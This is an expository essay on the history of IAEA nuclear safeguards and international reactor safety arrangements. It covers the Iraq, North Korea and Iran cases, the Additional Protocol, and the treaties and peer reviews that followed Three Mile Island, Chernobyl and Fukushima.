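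INFCIRC/153 gave the Agency more to inspect than INFCIRC/66 had, but also more limits on how to inspect it. The comparison below follows Rockwood.

| | INFCIRC/66 | INFCIRC/153 |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Listed plants, equipment and material | All peaceful nuclear material in the state |
| **Forbidden use** | Any military purpose | Nuclear explosives |
| **Routine access** | All relevant places, people and data | Strategic points and records |
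| **Amount of inspection** | Limited number of visits, with access at all times above 60 effective kilograms | Limited number of inspector-days |
| **Duration** | In newer agreements, until safeguards on every item end | Usually as long as the state stays in the NPT |

The limits were deliberate, and industrial countries made them a condition of joining. Ungerer wrote that the guarantees against undue interference were of "primary significance" to them. Governments also dropped some powers that the Statute had given the Agency over assisted projects, including control of surplus plutonium, the issue that had angered Bhabha in 1956. The old powers were stronger but had applied to very little, whereas by the end of 1982, 118 non-weapon states had joined the NPT, 39 of them with significant nuclear activities.

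The committee was less clear about plants that a state did not declare. Paragraph 2 gives the Agency a "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all peaceful nuclear material, but most of the procedures start from the state's own list. Ozga quotes Italy's governor, who could not imagine the Agency having to deal with material that a state had not put on the inventory. Committee members also rejected letting the Agency check reports from any source about a country's nuclear material. Australia warned that a hostile neighbour could plant a false report and set off what would amount to a police investigation. American representatives told an Agency official that the Agency did not need to look for secret programmes, because the United States would supply information when necessary.

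This suited all the negotiators, but there was also a serious argument for it. The lawyer Mason Willrich pointed out in 1968 that a system able to find secret weapons work would need access to any suspicious place in a country, and that many governments would probably have rejected the NPT rather than allow that.

Paragraph 42 requires a state to describe a new plant "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced". Until 1992, according to Rosenthal and colleagues, the standard subsidiary arrangements set the deadline at 180 days before the material arrived. A government could therefore have nearly finished an enrichment plant without telling the Agency and still have complied with its agreement.

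## How binding have safeguards been in practice?

In 1967 Philip Farley warned that a government determined to build a bomb could hide its work or leave the treaty. Iraq later hid its work, and North Korea hid part of its work and then left. Both had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force at the time, as Iran does now, so these three countries are the hardest test of how far safeguards bind.

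### Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. Inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year, mainly to check the highly enriched uranium fuel of its research reactors. On their last visit before the Gulf War, in November 1990, they found all the fuel in place.

After Iraq's defeat, UN Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 ordered it to give up any nuclear weapons work and gave the Agency the job of finding and destroying whatever existed. With much wider access than before and help from American intelligence, the inspectors found an industrial effort to enrich uranium. Iraq was using calutrons, which use large electromagnets to bend the paths of lighter and heavier uranium atoms by slightly different amounts. The United States had used them for the Hiroshima bomb and then dropped them as inefficient. Iraq was also developing centrifuges and had secretly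 separated a few grams of plutonium. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, some of this work went on close to the open research that inspectors had been visiting. Their routine access did not cover the nearby buildings.

The Board found Iraq in breach in July 1991, its first such finding against any state. Iraq's duty to declare the material had always been clear. But the inspectors had worked from Iraq's own list, as the negotiators of INFCIRC/153 had expected, and the material on that list was where Iraq said it was.

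Iraq had also planned to use its declared material for a bomb. In 1995 it admitted that after invading Kuwait in August 1990 it had ordered its scientists to extract the uranium from the safeguarded fuel, but the Gulf War stopped them. The Agency estimated that a state could turn such material into a weapon within one to three months. Visits were six months apart, so Iraq might have finished before inspectors noticed. The risk of early detection evidently did little to deter a government that was expecting a war.

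### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992, years after the treaty's deadline, and faced no penalty for the delay. It then told the Agency that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and that the amount was less than 100 grams.

Inspectors took samples that contradicted North Korea's account of its plutonium separation. Part of any plutonium from a reactor decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium shows how long ago the plutonium was last purified. The samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over about three years. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that looked like hidden stores for the resulting waste. In February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, saying they were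 military sites, and the Board gave it a month to comply. In March, before the deadline, North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT.

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice if the party itself decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993. In April the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council, which called on it to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no penalty. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

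The special inspection never took place. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for oil and the promise of two power reactors, and the Agency monitored the freeze for eight years. The deal collapsed in late 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty at once, since only one day remained of the notice period it had begun in 1993. The Board again reported North Korea to the Security Council, which imposed no significant sanctions until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

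Unlike in Iraq, the inspectors caught the false declaration themselves, within months of their first visit. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, they took their samples at plants the United States almost certainly could not have visited. Enforcement then failed. The Agency had a legal right to ask for access but could not compel it, and the Security Council, which could, chose not to.

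### What the Additional Protocol added

After the Iraqi case, governments accepted that the Agency had to look for undeclared plants as well as count declared material. The Board could do some of this without new law. In 1992 it confirmed that the Agency could demand special inspections at undeclared sites. It also required states to report new plants as soon as they decided to build them, and later endorsed environmental sampling at places inspectors could already enter. For these samples, inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths and send the dust to laboratories. Enrichment plants shed particles that are very hard to clean up completely, and a single particle can reveal how far the uranium has been enriched.

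For the rest, the Agency needed new powers, which it got in May 1997 when the Board approved the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must declare much more than nuclear material: its uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, every building on a nuclear site, factories that make centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit any place on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also ask to go elsewhere in the country to resolve a question about the state's declarations. But the Agency may not check the declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and the state can shield commercial and military secrets during a visit. If the state cannot give access to a place it has not declared, it may try to satisfy the Agency by other means.

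The Additional Protocol remains optional because each safeguards agreement is a treaty between a state and the Agency, and the Board cannot change it without the state's consent. The NPT leaves the content of safeguards to these agreements, and by 1997 governments had treated INFCIRC/153 as their full obligation for 25 years. Some governments have since argued that the NPT should now be read as requiring the Protocol too. Others reply that they already accept inspections from which the weapon states are exempt, and that they have no obligation to do more while those states keep their arsenals. Brazil and Egypt have long refused the Protocol on roughly these grounds, and Egypt also points to Israel. The NPT's 2010 review conference agreed that signing a protocol is each state's "sovereign decision", and that a protocol is binding once in force.

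Since 2011 the main exporting countries have put some pressure on the holdouts by agreeing to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology only to states that have a protocol, with an allowance for the regional inspection system that Argentina and Brazil share. This restriction matters little to a country that does not want to buy such technology or can build its own.

About 45 of the 185 states with comprehensive agreements still have no Additional Protocol in force. Most of them have little nuclear industry, so the number exaggerates the gap. The lack is serious for a country with a large programme, because the Agency will conclude only that the country's *declared* material remains in peaceful use, not that it has no hidden material. Governments designed the protocol's inspections to prevent another Iraq, but the inspections need a country's consent, and a government with something to hide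 has the most reason to refuse.

### Iran

In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building a large enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran could argue that it did not yet have to declare the plant under the old 180-day rule, which still applied to it. But inspectors then found that Iran had breached its obligations by importing uranium and running enrichment experiments without reporting them. Iran signed a protocol in 2003 but has never ratified it. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and imposed a series of sanctions when it refused.

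Under a 2015 deal with six major powers, Iran limited its enrichment and applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily. The United States left the deal in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Protocol and the rule about reporting new plants early. The Agency holds that Iran has no right to drop the reporting rule, but Iran could lawfully stop applying the Protocol because it had never been in force there.

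By June 2025 Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and inspectors had measured nearly all of it. This stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The Agency's figure for a first bomb is 25 kilograms, so the stock would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, and most of the enrichment work is already done. The safeguards agreement does not restrict how far a state may enrich uranium, so Iran got this close to weapon-grade material while its enrichment plants were under inspection.

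On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed for years to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The Board also found that the Agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. Iran responded the same day by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit on the 13th. Israel began bombing that morning, and the United States joined on the 22nd.

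The Agency withdrew its inspectors, and in July Iran passed a law suspending co-operation. The IAEA Director General's report of 4 June 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*, describes what followed. In Cairo in September 2025, Iran and the Agency agreed procedures for new inspections, but Iran cancelled the arrangement in November, on the day the Board passed another resolution against it. Iran argued that the attacks had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The Agency answered that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

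Inspectors' access to Iran's nuclear facilities shrank in stages. According to the Agency, the 2025 strikes damaged seven of the 22 declared facilities that had held nuclear material, and it has not been inside any of those seven since. Thirteen others were undamaged, and by late February 2026 inspectors had visited each of them at least once, except a power station in the early stages of construction, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. Over the next three months inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station, in the first days of June, and in the following quarter they visited no facilities. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, reports that Bushehr was again the only place they visited in the quarter before the Board's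 November meeting. Bushehr's fuel is among the least useful in the country for making a bomb.

The Agency has had to watch the rest by satellite. In February 2026 it saw vehicles coming and going at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium. It asked to go in but did not get access. In November, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the Agency still did not know exactly where the new enrichment plant was or whether the plant held any nuclear material.

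Iran has a case for keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites, some of which may be dangerous to enter, although the four Western governments leading the matter on the Board say that Grossi sees no technical obstacle. But bomb damage cannot explain why inspectors also lost access to laboratories that were not bombed in 2025 and that Iran had let them visit the previous winter. A fear that inspections help Iran's enemies choose targets would explain it better.

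The Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but it does not say how soon. The Board put off reporting Iran for 15 months. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, lists each postponement and argues that patience had brought no improvement. In June 2026 the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to renew its demands for a full inventory and for access. On 9 September it voted 23 to 3 to report Iran, with Russia, China and Niger voting against.

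The Board's resolution reporting Iran to the UN Security Council has had little effect. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, thought action by the Council unlikely because Russia and China can veto it. Eight days after the Board's vote, they vetoed a related measure that would have kept the panel of experts that monitors sanctions on Iran. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) quotes the Russian delegation as saying that the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue altogether. Western governments hold that the old sanctions came back into force in September 2025, so the permanent members now disagree about whether any UN sanctions on Iran are in force.

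The NPT's review conference in the spring of 2026 ended without agreed conclusions. Many states wanted it to express concern about the Board's finding against Iran, while Iran wanted it to condemn the attacks on its safeguarded plants. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the United States insisted on keeping a line in the draft that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", which Iran would not accept. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, withheld the text when he saw there was no consensus, and called the failure "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes more narrowly that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes. The failure changed no state's legal obligations. The conference was never likely to pass judgement on a breach, because it works by consensus and the accused state takes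 part, whereas the Board could do so because it votes by majority.

### The countries outside

None of the nine countries that have nuclear weapons is under comprehensive safeguards in practice. The Agency inspects few of the civil plants that the five weapon states have offered for inspection. In India, Pakistan and Israel, it can inspect mostly plants that involved foreign supplies. In Israel, for example, it inspects a small American-supplied research reactor at Soreq but not the reactor at Dimona, which outside experts generally regard as the source of Israel's plutonium. Pakistan has safeguards on its power stations but not on its weapons plants.

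India gained the most from staying outside the NPT. From 1992 the main suppliers required comprehensive safeguards of any non-weapon state that wanted to buy a reactor, but in 2008, at American urging, they exempted India. In return India put 14 of its 22 power reactors, of its own choosing, under safeguards. The exemption did bring inspectors into plants they would otherwise never have seen, as its supporters said, but it also showed other governments that a country could refuse the NPT, test bombs, and still have both nuclear weapons and nuclear trade.

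### Did safeguards miss what mattered?

Critics say that safeguards have kept good accounts of material that few governments were stealing, while the real weapons programmes went on elsewhere. Much of the record supports them. A war exposed Iraq's programme, and an exile group revealed Iran's site at Natanz. Libya, which had been buying centrifuges and a bomb design on the black market, gave them up in 2003 after British and American intelligence had penetrated its supply network. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that the Agency later judged was very likely a reactor. Each of these countries had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but inspectors made the discovery themselves only in North Korea.

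The Office of Technology Assessment, which was broadly sympathetic to the Agency, concluded that the Agency's traditional work of detecting misuse of safeguarded material had addressed only part of the problem, and probably not the most important part. It also said that safeguards could not stop a state from stockpiling material in a civil programme and then leaving the treaty. It too doubted that the Agency could accurately account for material at plants as large as Rokkasho.

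Defenders reply that this counts only the cheats and omits governments that did not cheat because they expected to be caught. That is a fair point but hard to test, since a government that drops the idea of a bomb seldom explains why. There is better evidence that safeguards make cheating harder. Nobody is known to have secretly built a bomb from material that inspectors were accounting for. Iraq had reactor fuel at hand but spent years and very large sums on a separate, hidden route with obsolete machines, and turned to the fuel only when war was close. Safeguards were not the only reason, since Israel had bombed Iraq's largest reactor in 1981 and export controls kept Iraq from getting better equipment. Still, a country that must build every stage in secret needs more time and people, and gives foreign intelligence services more to find.

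Other governments have also acted on the Agency's findings. The case for sanctions on Iran after 2006 rested on what inspectors had documented, and those sanctions helped bring about the 2015 deal. After inspectors found that North Korea had made a false declaration, it froze its reactor, which then produced no plutonium for eight years. American intelligence alone would have persuaded fewer governments, particularly after its mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

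The consequences of a finding have depended on who the state's allies are. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77 percent. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find non-compliance. Iranian diplomats still remember the case, though the tiny amount and South Korea's co-operation may be reason enough for the Board's decision.

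Alvira (2026) notes in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* that the Board's finding seemed to begin an escalation that ended in the airstrikes of June 2025, and that Iran accused the Director General of bias. The Agency's members have long held that an armed attack on peaceful nuclear plants violates international law, and Grossi repeated this on the day the bombing began, but this position did not protect Iran's plants. A government now deciding whether to accept the Additional Protocol has to consider that full declarations might serve as a list of targets as well as reassure its neighbours. Iran is still a party to the NPT, but could leave on three months' notice.

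## Why did reactor accidents not lead to international safety inspectors?

After inspectors missed Iraq's weapons programme, governments gave the Agency wider powers to look for hidden plants. The reactor accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima had a weaker effect. Governments gave the Agency more safety work and signed treaties requiring them to report accidents and regulate their own power plants. They never gave outsiders a right to inspect those plants, although several people proposed something close to it.

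### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island overheated and part of its core melted. Very little radiation escaped from the containment building, and the accident caused no physical injuries, but it was the first major accident at a civil nuclear power station. Utilities around the world ordered eight new plants that year and cancelled 14.

The Agency's Director General, Sigvard Eklund, called together leading safety experts. According to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, they recommended that states test their emergency plans, agree in advance to help one another, and routinely ask the Agency to check their safety work. Eklund also wanted two treaties, one obliging states to report an accident promptly and one on assistance afterwards. The United States proposed its own treaty on information and co-operation. Lodewijk van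 Gorkom, a Dutch diplomat who later chaired the drafting of the reporting and assistance treaties, recalls in the IAEA's *Personal Reflections* (1997) that Britain and others opposed the American proposal.

The Board decided that clear guidelines would be enough. It welcomed a larger safety programme as long as voluntary contributions paid for it in 1979, and it was wary of adding permanent staff. France, West Germany, Canada and Britain reminded the other members that national authorities are ultimately responsible for safety.

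The likely reason for this decision is that Three Mile Island had harmed nobody abroad, so few governments saw a need for Eklund's treaties, which would mainly have obliged a government to warn others after an accident. Dislike of foreign inspectors cannot explain the decision, because the treaties did not provide for any.

Commercial secrecy was also an obstacle. The IAEA had tried for years to set up a worldwide system for reporting mishaps at nuclear plants, but met resistance, apparently because repeated reports about one design could embarrass its manufacturer. The Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of industrial countries within the OECD, began a trial of such a system in 1980, and the IAEA opened it to all its members in 1983. By April 1997 its database held 2,522 reports, which suggests that governments would share a good deal as long as they could choose what to send.

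### Chernobyl

Early on 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl's fourth reactor, in Soviet Ukraine, were testing whether a slowing turbine could power essential equipment until the emergency generators started. To keep the reactor running at very low power, they broke their own rules, withdrew most of the control rods and switched off some of the safety systems. The power surged. They dropped the rods back in, but a design fault in the rods probably made the surge worse, and explosions tore the reactor open.

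The Soviet authorities already had warnings about this type of reactor, the RBMK. Accidents in 1975 and 1982 had exposed major weaknesses in it, and engineers had discovered the fault in the rods in 1983 at an RBMK in Lithuania. An international inspector with a right to see those records could have learned of these problems, but the government could still have hidden the records. Inspectors who visited only the plant might have seen nothing wrong.

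According to Fischer, 28 people died of radiation sickness within three months and two more died of other injuries. The authorities evacuated about 116,000 people that year. An international conference in 1996 estimated that radiation would eventually cause about 6,600 fatal cancers among the 7.1 million residents of the contaminated areas, compared with 870,000 cancer deaths from other causes. The conference warned that such estimates were very uncertain.

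Hans Blix, who had succeeded Eklund, flew to Moscow in early May. On 21 May he told a special meeting of the Board that the Agency needed a comprehensive safety programme without delay, including more binding international rules. The Board agreed to have experts draft the two treaties it had turned down after Three Mile Island. It also set limits on the cost of the whole response.

Van Gorkom's group wrote both treaties in three weeks that August. He attributes the speed to the shock of the accident, Blix's refusal to allow more time, and the Agency's earlier guidelines, which gave the group a text to work from. A Soviet delegate, Oleg Khlestov, helped settle the last disputes. The General Conference approved both treaties in September, and the convention on early notification came into force on 27 October. It requires a state to tell the Agency and the countries at risk about an accident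 that could spread significant radiation across a border. The convention on assistance, which sets out how states ask for and give help, came into force in February 1987, and Brazil made the first request under it that year.

The two treaties apply only after an accident. On prevention, the same General Conference declared that each country was responsible for achieving "the highest level of safety". Many delegations wanted binding safety rules, but several important nuclear power states insisted that safety remain an exclusively national matter. Sweden then proposed only a committee on nuclear safety, open to all members, but that proposal also failed. In van Gorkom's view, operators, regulators and builders of reactors had "closed ranks" behind national control, and much of the political momentum had gone within five months of the accident.

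A working group of experts met later in the year, and many of its members explicitly opposed mandatory standards. "Enough is enough!", one member of the Board said of further safety work. In 1988 the United States, France and other large nuclear powers declined to sponsor a modest Dutch resolution on safety, and insisted on replacing the word "priority" with "emphasis". The Agency's biggest contributors also held its budget to zero growth after 1987, which limited what Blix could do on safety and safeguards. Van Gorkom lost these arguments and was clearly still annoyed about them ten years later, but Fischer's account of the decisions agrees with his.

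Governments accepted a duty to report accidents but refused binding rules on prevention. The reporting duty required nothing of them until an accident happened, and other European governments had seen the need for it in April 1986, when the Soviet Union did not promptly tell them about Chernobyl. Rules on prevention would have applied to every reactor every day, including hundreds that their owners thought safe. Western governments could also argue, with some justification, that no Western power stations were like Chernobyl.

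### A treaty meant to encourage

The idea of a preventive treaty returned in September 1991, at a nuclear safety conference that the Agency held in Vienna at the European Community's suggestion. Klaus Töpfer, the German environment minister, presided and proposed starting work on a convention. Klaus Stadie of the Nuclear Energy Agency regretted that governments had not treated safety "with the same urgency as the safeguarding of nuclear fuel". He thought an international safety body, had one existed since the 1950s, might have prevented both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. This is doubtful for Three Mile Island, because the United States already had one of the most experienced regulators in the world.

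The experts at the conference did not agree on binding standards and recognised only "the potential value of a step-by-step approach" to a treaty. Töpfer still called for legally binding agreements in his closing speech. Later that month the General Conference asked Blix for an outline.

*International convention on nuclear safety*, by Jankowitsch and Flakus, describes how the convention was drafted. Between May 1992 and February 1994, some 90 to 120 experts from about 50 countries met seven times under a Canadian chairman, Z. Domaratzki. They agreed early on to take the main obligations from a short Agency document of general safety principles. They left out the Agency's detailed codes because they feared that putting them in a treaty would make them hard to change.

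In October 1992 the experts agreed that the treaty should have an "incentive character". According to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1995), which explains the treaty to the Senate, this meant that governments would commit to fundamental principles even if their regulators were still weak. They would then report to one another regularly, and over time reporting and self-improvement were supposed to bring everyone to a higher level of safety.

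This made most sense for the countries with the most dangerous plants. Lithuania got more than four fifths of its electricity from two RBMK reactors, and Bulgaria and Slovakia got over two fifths of theirs from Soviet-designed plants, the oldest of which lacked several safety features that Western regulators required. If a treaty had set standards that these reactors could not meet, the three governments would probably have stayed out rather than lose so much of their electricity, and nobody would have had a formal occasion to question them. But a treaty easy enough for every government to join may not require any of them to change much.

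Article 6 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each party to have the safety of its existing plants reviewed as soon as possible and to make all "reasonably practicable improvements" as a matter of urgency. If a plant cannot be improved, "plans should be implemented to shut down" the plant as soon as practically possible. The word "should" does not make the shutdown compulsory, although Fischer and the State Department both describe it that way. Governments may also consider their energy supply, the alternatives, and the social and economic effects when they choose a date, and each government decides for itself whether a plant fails the review. Lithuania closed its two RBMK reactors in 2004 and 2009 because the European Union had made this a condition of membership.

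Other articles are firmer. Every party must have a licensing system, ban unlicensed reactors, inspect plants and be able to suspend or revoke a licence. It must also keep its regulator effectively separate from any organisation that promotes nuclear energy.

The treaty leaves out enrichment and reprocessing plants, where safeguards inspectors concentrate their effort.

The parties check compliance only by questioning one another's reports, and their discussions are confidential. They must agree on the public summary by consensus, so a government can block criticism of itself. If two parties disagree about what the treaty requires, they consult each other at a meeting and have no court or arbitrator to turn to. Van Gorkom considered the review process a new and important step, but noted that the treaty had no sanctions and no plant inspections like those the Agency's experts were already carrying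 out by invitation.

A diplomatic conference of 84 countries adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety on 17 June 1994 without a vote. It came into force on 24 October 1996, more than ten years after Blix asked the Board for binding rules.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power and cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Three reactors melted down, and about 80,000 people had to leave their homes.

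Japan had been a party to the Convention since it came into force, and the other parties had examined its reports at four review meetings. The Agency had also sent a team to review Japan's nuclear regulator in 2007. Yet the regulator still belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, despite the Convention's article on separating regulation from promotion. Japan set up an independent regulator only in 2012, after the accident. No one can know whether a more independent regulator would have made the owner build a higher sea wall or protect its emergency generators from flooding. But this was the kind of weakness that peer review should have caught, and four rounds of questions had not led Japan to fix it.

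Yukiya Amano, the Japanese diplomat who led the IAEA, made the boldest proposal at an agency ministerial conference in June 2011. Countries with nuclear power would consent in advance to reviews of all their plants, and the IAEA would pick plants at random, perhaps one in ten over three years. It would share the reports with all member states and send follow-up missions to check whether operators had acted on them. Amano argued that operators would have an extra incentive to run a plant well if they knew it might be reviewed. Random safeguards inspections rely on the same reasoning. The scheme needed no new treaty, and he hoped to start within 12 to 18 months.

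Governments would have given up very little under this plan, because the reviewers' findings would still have been advice and a bad report would have carried no penalty. The cost would also have been small. Reviewing one in ten of the world's 440 or so reactors would have meant about 15 visits a year. That is two or three times as many as the Agency was making in the early 1990s, but very little compared with its safeguards work.

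Member states weakened the plan over the summer, according to the successive drafts compared in Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011). The Agency first dropped the random selection and the target of 10 percent. One draft still had countries "commit to periodically invite peer reviews", but in the next, dated 29 August, they were only "strongly encouraged to voluntarily host" them. Diplomats told Reuters that the United States, India, Pakistan and China were among the countries stressing the role of national authorities, while France wanted stricter international action. One Western diplomat said that people were "less willing" to act together as "thoughts of Fukushima fade slightly".

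The Board approved the plan by consensus on 13 September. Dahl's *IAEA States Adopt Nuclear Safety Action Plan* describes it as a series of voluntary steps. Germany, France, Switzerland, Singapore, Canada and Denmark said openly that they wanted more, according to Eco-Business' *IAEA states back post-Fukushima nuclear safety plan*. It also reports that the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, called for mandatory safety inspections in a speech at the United Nations that month. Lynch's *Atomic Agency Agrees to 'Watered-down' Nuclear Safety Tests* (2011) reports that critics called the plan "timid".

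France, Germany and Canada had insisted on national responsibility in 1979, so governments do change their minds about this. Germany was by now closing its reactors. France was still building and exporting them, and may have expected strict rules to hurt its competitors more than itself, though nobody seems to have said so on record.

Hibbs gives two reasons why states resist international regulation of safety. A binding minimum standard would be hard to raise later, and an international regulator might make it less clear that the state with jurisdiction over a plant is responsible for its safety. Both are serious objections to a binding code, but they are much weaker objections to Amano's plan, which set no new standard and left every decision to the national regulator. One diplomat told Reuters that some states "don't want beefed-up peer reviews". A government with many reactors and a regulator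 it trusts could reasonably see little benefit in more outside reviews, and any government might worry that every other member would receive an unfavourable report on one of its plants.

### The Swiss amendment

Switzerland tried to change the treaty instead. In December 2013 it proposed adding a paragraph to Article 18 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers design and construction. According to the Convention's record of the proposal, the paragraph would have required builders to design and construct new plants with the aim of preventing accidents and, if one happened, avoiding releases that contaminate the surroundings for a long time. Governments would also have had to apply these aims to existing plants when deciding on improvements, which would have cost more for a country with dozens of old reactors.

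At the review meeting in spring 2014, the parties voted to send the proposal to a diplomatic conference within a year. The Swiss regulator, ENSI (2014), called the vote a significant success but warned that the process was not finished. The amendment still needed a two-thirds majority. The elEconomista's *US Europeans row over postFukushima nuclear safety step* quotes a European diplomat as saying that some governments opposed it because "it is a matter of national sovereignty."

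*U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015) reports that the United States led the opposition. Opponents argued that the amendment would get stuck for years in national parliaments. This was a reasonable concern, since governments had agreed in 2005 to amend the convention on protecting nuclear material from theft, and ten years later that amendment was still not in force. An amendment that only some countries ratified would also have left the parties under two sets of rules. But slow ratification is just as much a reason to start early, and the supporters presumably expected it.

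The conference met for one day, on 9 February 2015. Its president was Rafael Mariano Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna and now the Agency's Director General. The IAEA reported at the time that when he saw the Swiss text could not win consensus, he offered a declaration instead. The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety accepted it unanimously as the *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety* (2015).

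The Vienna Declaration repeats most of the Swiss aims for new plants. For existing plants, it calls for regular safety assessments and timely improvements where reasonably practicable, which is close to what Article 6 already required. It is a political commitment and does not amend the treaty. ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety* presents the result as a success for Switzerland. In one respect it was, because the parties now take the declaration into account in their national reports. BMUV's *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, a German environment ministry page, notes that the same technical principles already applied to European Union members. So the European governments that pressed hardest for the amendment had little left to change at home, and most of the burden would have fallen on other countries.

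### Reviews by invitation

Many of the governments refusing compulsory inspections were inviting inspectors in. The Agency's best-known safety visits are by Operational Safety Review Teams (OSARTs). It created the teams in 1982 and sent the first one to South Korea in 1983. A typical team in the 1990s had five or six experts from different countries and two or three Agency staff. They spent about three weeks at a plant looking at management, maintenance, radiation protection and emergency planning, then sent the government a report with recommendations.

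Requests for OSARTs jumped after Chernobyl, especially from rich countries. The Agency sent six in 1986 and 11 in 1989, and then five to seven a year until 1995. By the end of that year it had made 79 visits and 31 follow-up visits, to 69 plants in 28 countries. Every member with a working power reactor had received at least one visit, except Belgium, India and Kazakhstan.

The Agency developed other kinds of missions as well:

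| Type of mission | Began | Carried out by mid-1995 (OSARTs: end of 1995) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of research reactors | 1972 | 123 in 37 states |
| Operation of power plants (OSART) | 1983 | 79, plus 31 follow-ups |
| Analysis of mishaps at plants | 1986 | 61, plus 66 for training |
| Calculations of accident risk | 1988 | 35 |
| Siting, earthquakes and other engineering questions | 1989 | 99 to 24 countries |

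Most of the early research-reactor missions had a firmer legal basis than the others, because a state that had acquired its reactor through the Agency often had to accept a safety assessment as a condition. This requirement was left over from the earlier plan to attach safety rules to supplies.

There is some good evidence that these visits led to improvements. About two thirds of the engineering missions examined earthquake risks, mostly in the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, where designers had built reactor halls like ordinary industrial buildings, with little bracing against earthquakes. Bulgaria, Slovakia, Hungary and Armenia afterwards decided to strengthen plants. Fischer judges the missions "as a rule influential and effective", and adds that when a team finds glaring faults, the Agency writes to the government and strongly urges it to fix them. He had worked at the Agency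 for more than twenty years, so he is not a neutral judge. He reports more mixed results for the RBMK reactors. By 1996 experts had agreed on what was wrong with them, but some plants had made considerably more of the recommended improvements than others. Western money also paid for much of the work in Eastern Europe, which makes it hard to say how much the advice achieved by itself.

An OSART visit also does not check whether a plant complies with national rules or try to judge its overall safety, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*. The government chooses which plant to show and when. After Fukushima, the IAEA's action plan asked every country with nuclear power to host an OSART within three years. The UK government's *IAEA Action Plan UK progress report* (2013) shows that Britain was still deciding whether to do so two years later.

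Even plants that welcome safety reviews are not reviewed often. The Paks plant in Hungary received OSARTs in 1988, 2001 and 2014, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Paks safety review completed* describes a fourth, which lasted 18 days. At that rate a plant is reviewed about once a decade, whereas inspectors check the nuclear material at a power station at least once a year.

Since 1988 the Agency has also reviewed regulators. A recent 12-day mission to China had a team of 24, including regulators from the United States, Russia, France and Pakistan, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework*. China had asked for the review, although in 2011 it was one of the governments that resisted making such reviews mandatory. European Union law now requires member states to invite them at least every ten years.

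Plant operators have set up their own system alongside government regulation. After Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to collect and share reports of mishaps. In 1989 operators from around the world, including the Soviet Union, held the first meeting of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, or WANO, in Moscow. WANO sends teams of experienced staff to review one another's plants and keeps their reports confidential. Operators have a strong motive to take part, because an accident at one company's plant can make all of them lose customers and permits. Confidentiality probably makes them franker with each other than they would be with a government, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how well the system works.

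### What a review meeting produces

At the Convention's latest review meeting, in April 2026, the parties spent the first week in seven country groups, discussing the national reports one by one. Each group mixed countries with large nuclear programmes and countries with none. The groups can identify a "good practice", an "area of good performance", a "challenge" or a "suggestion", but they do not give marks or declare a party in breach.

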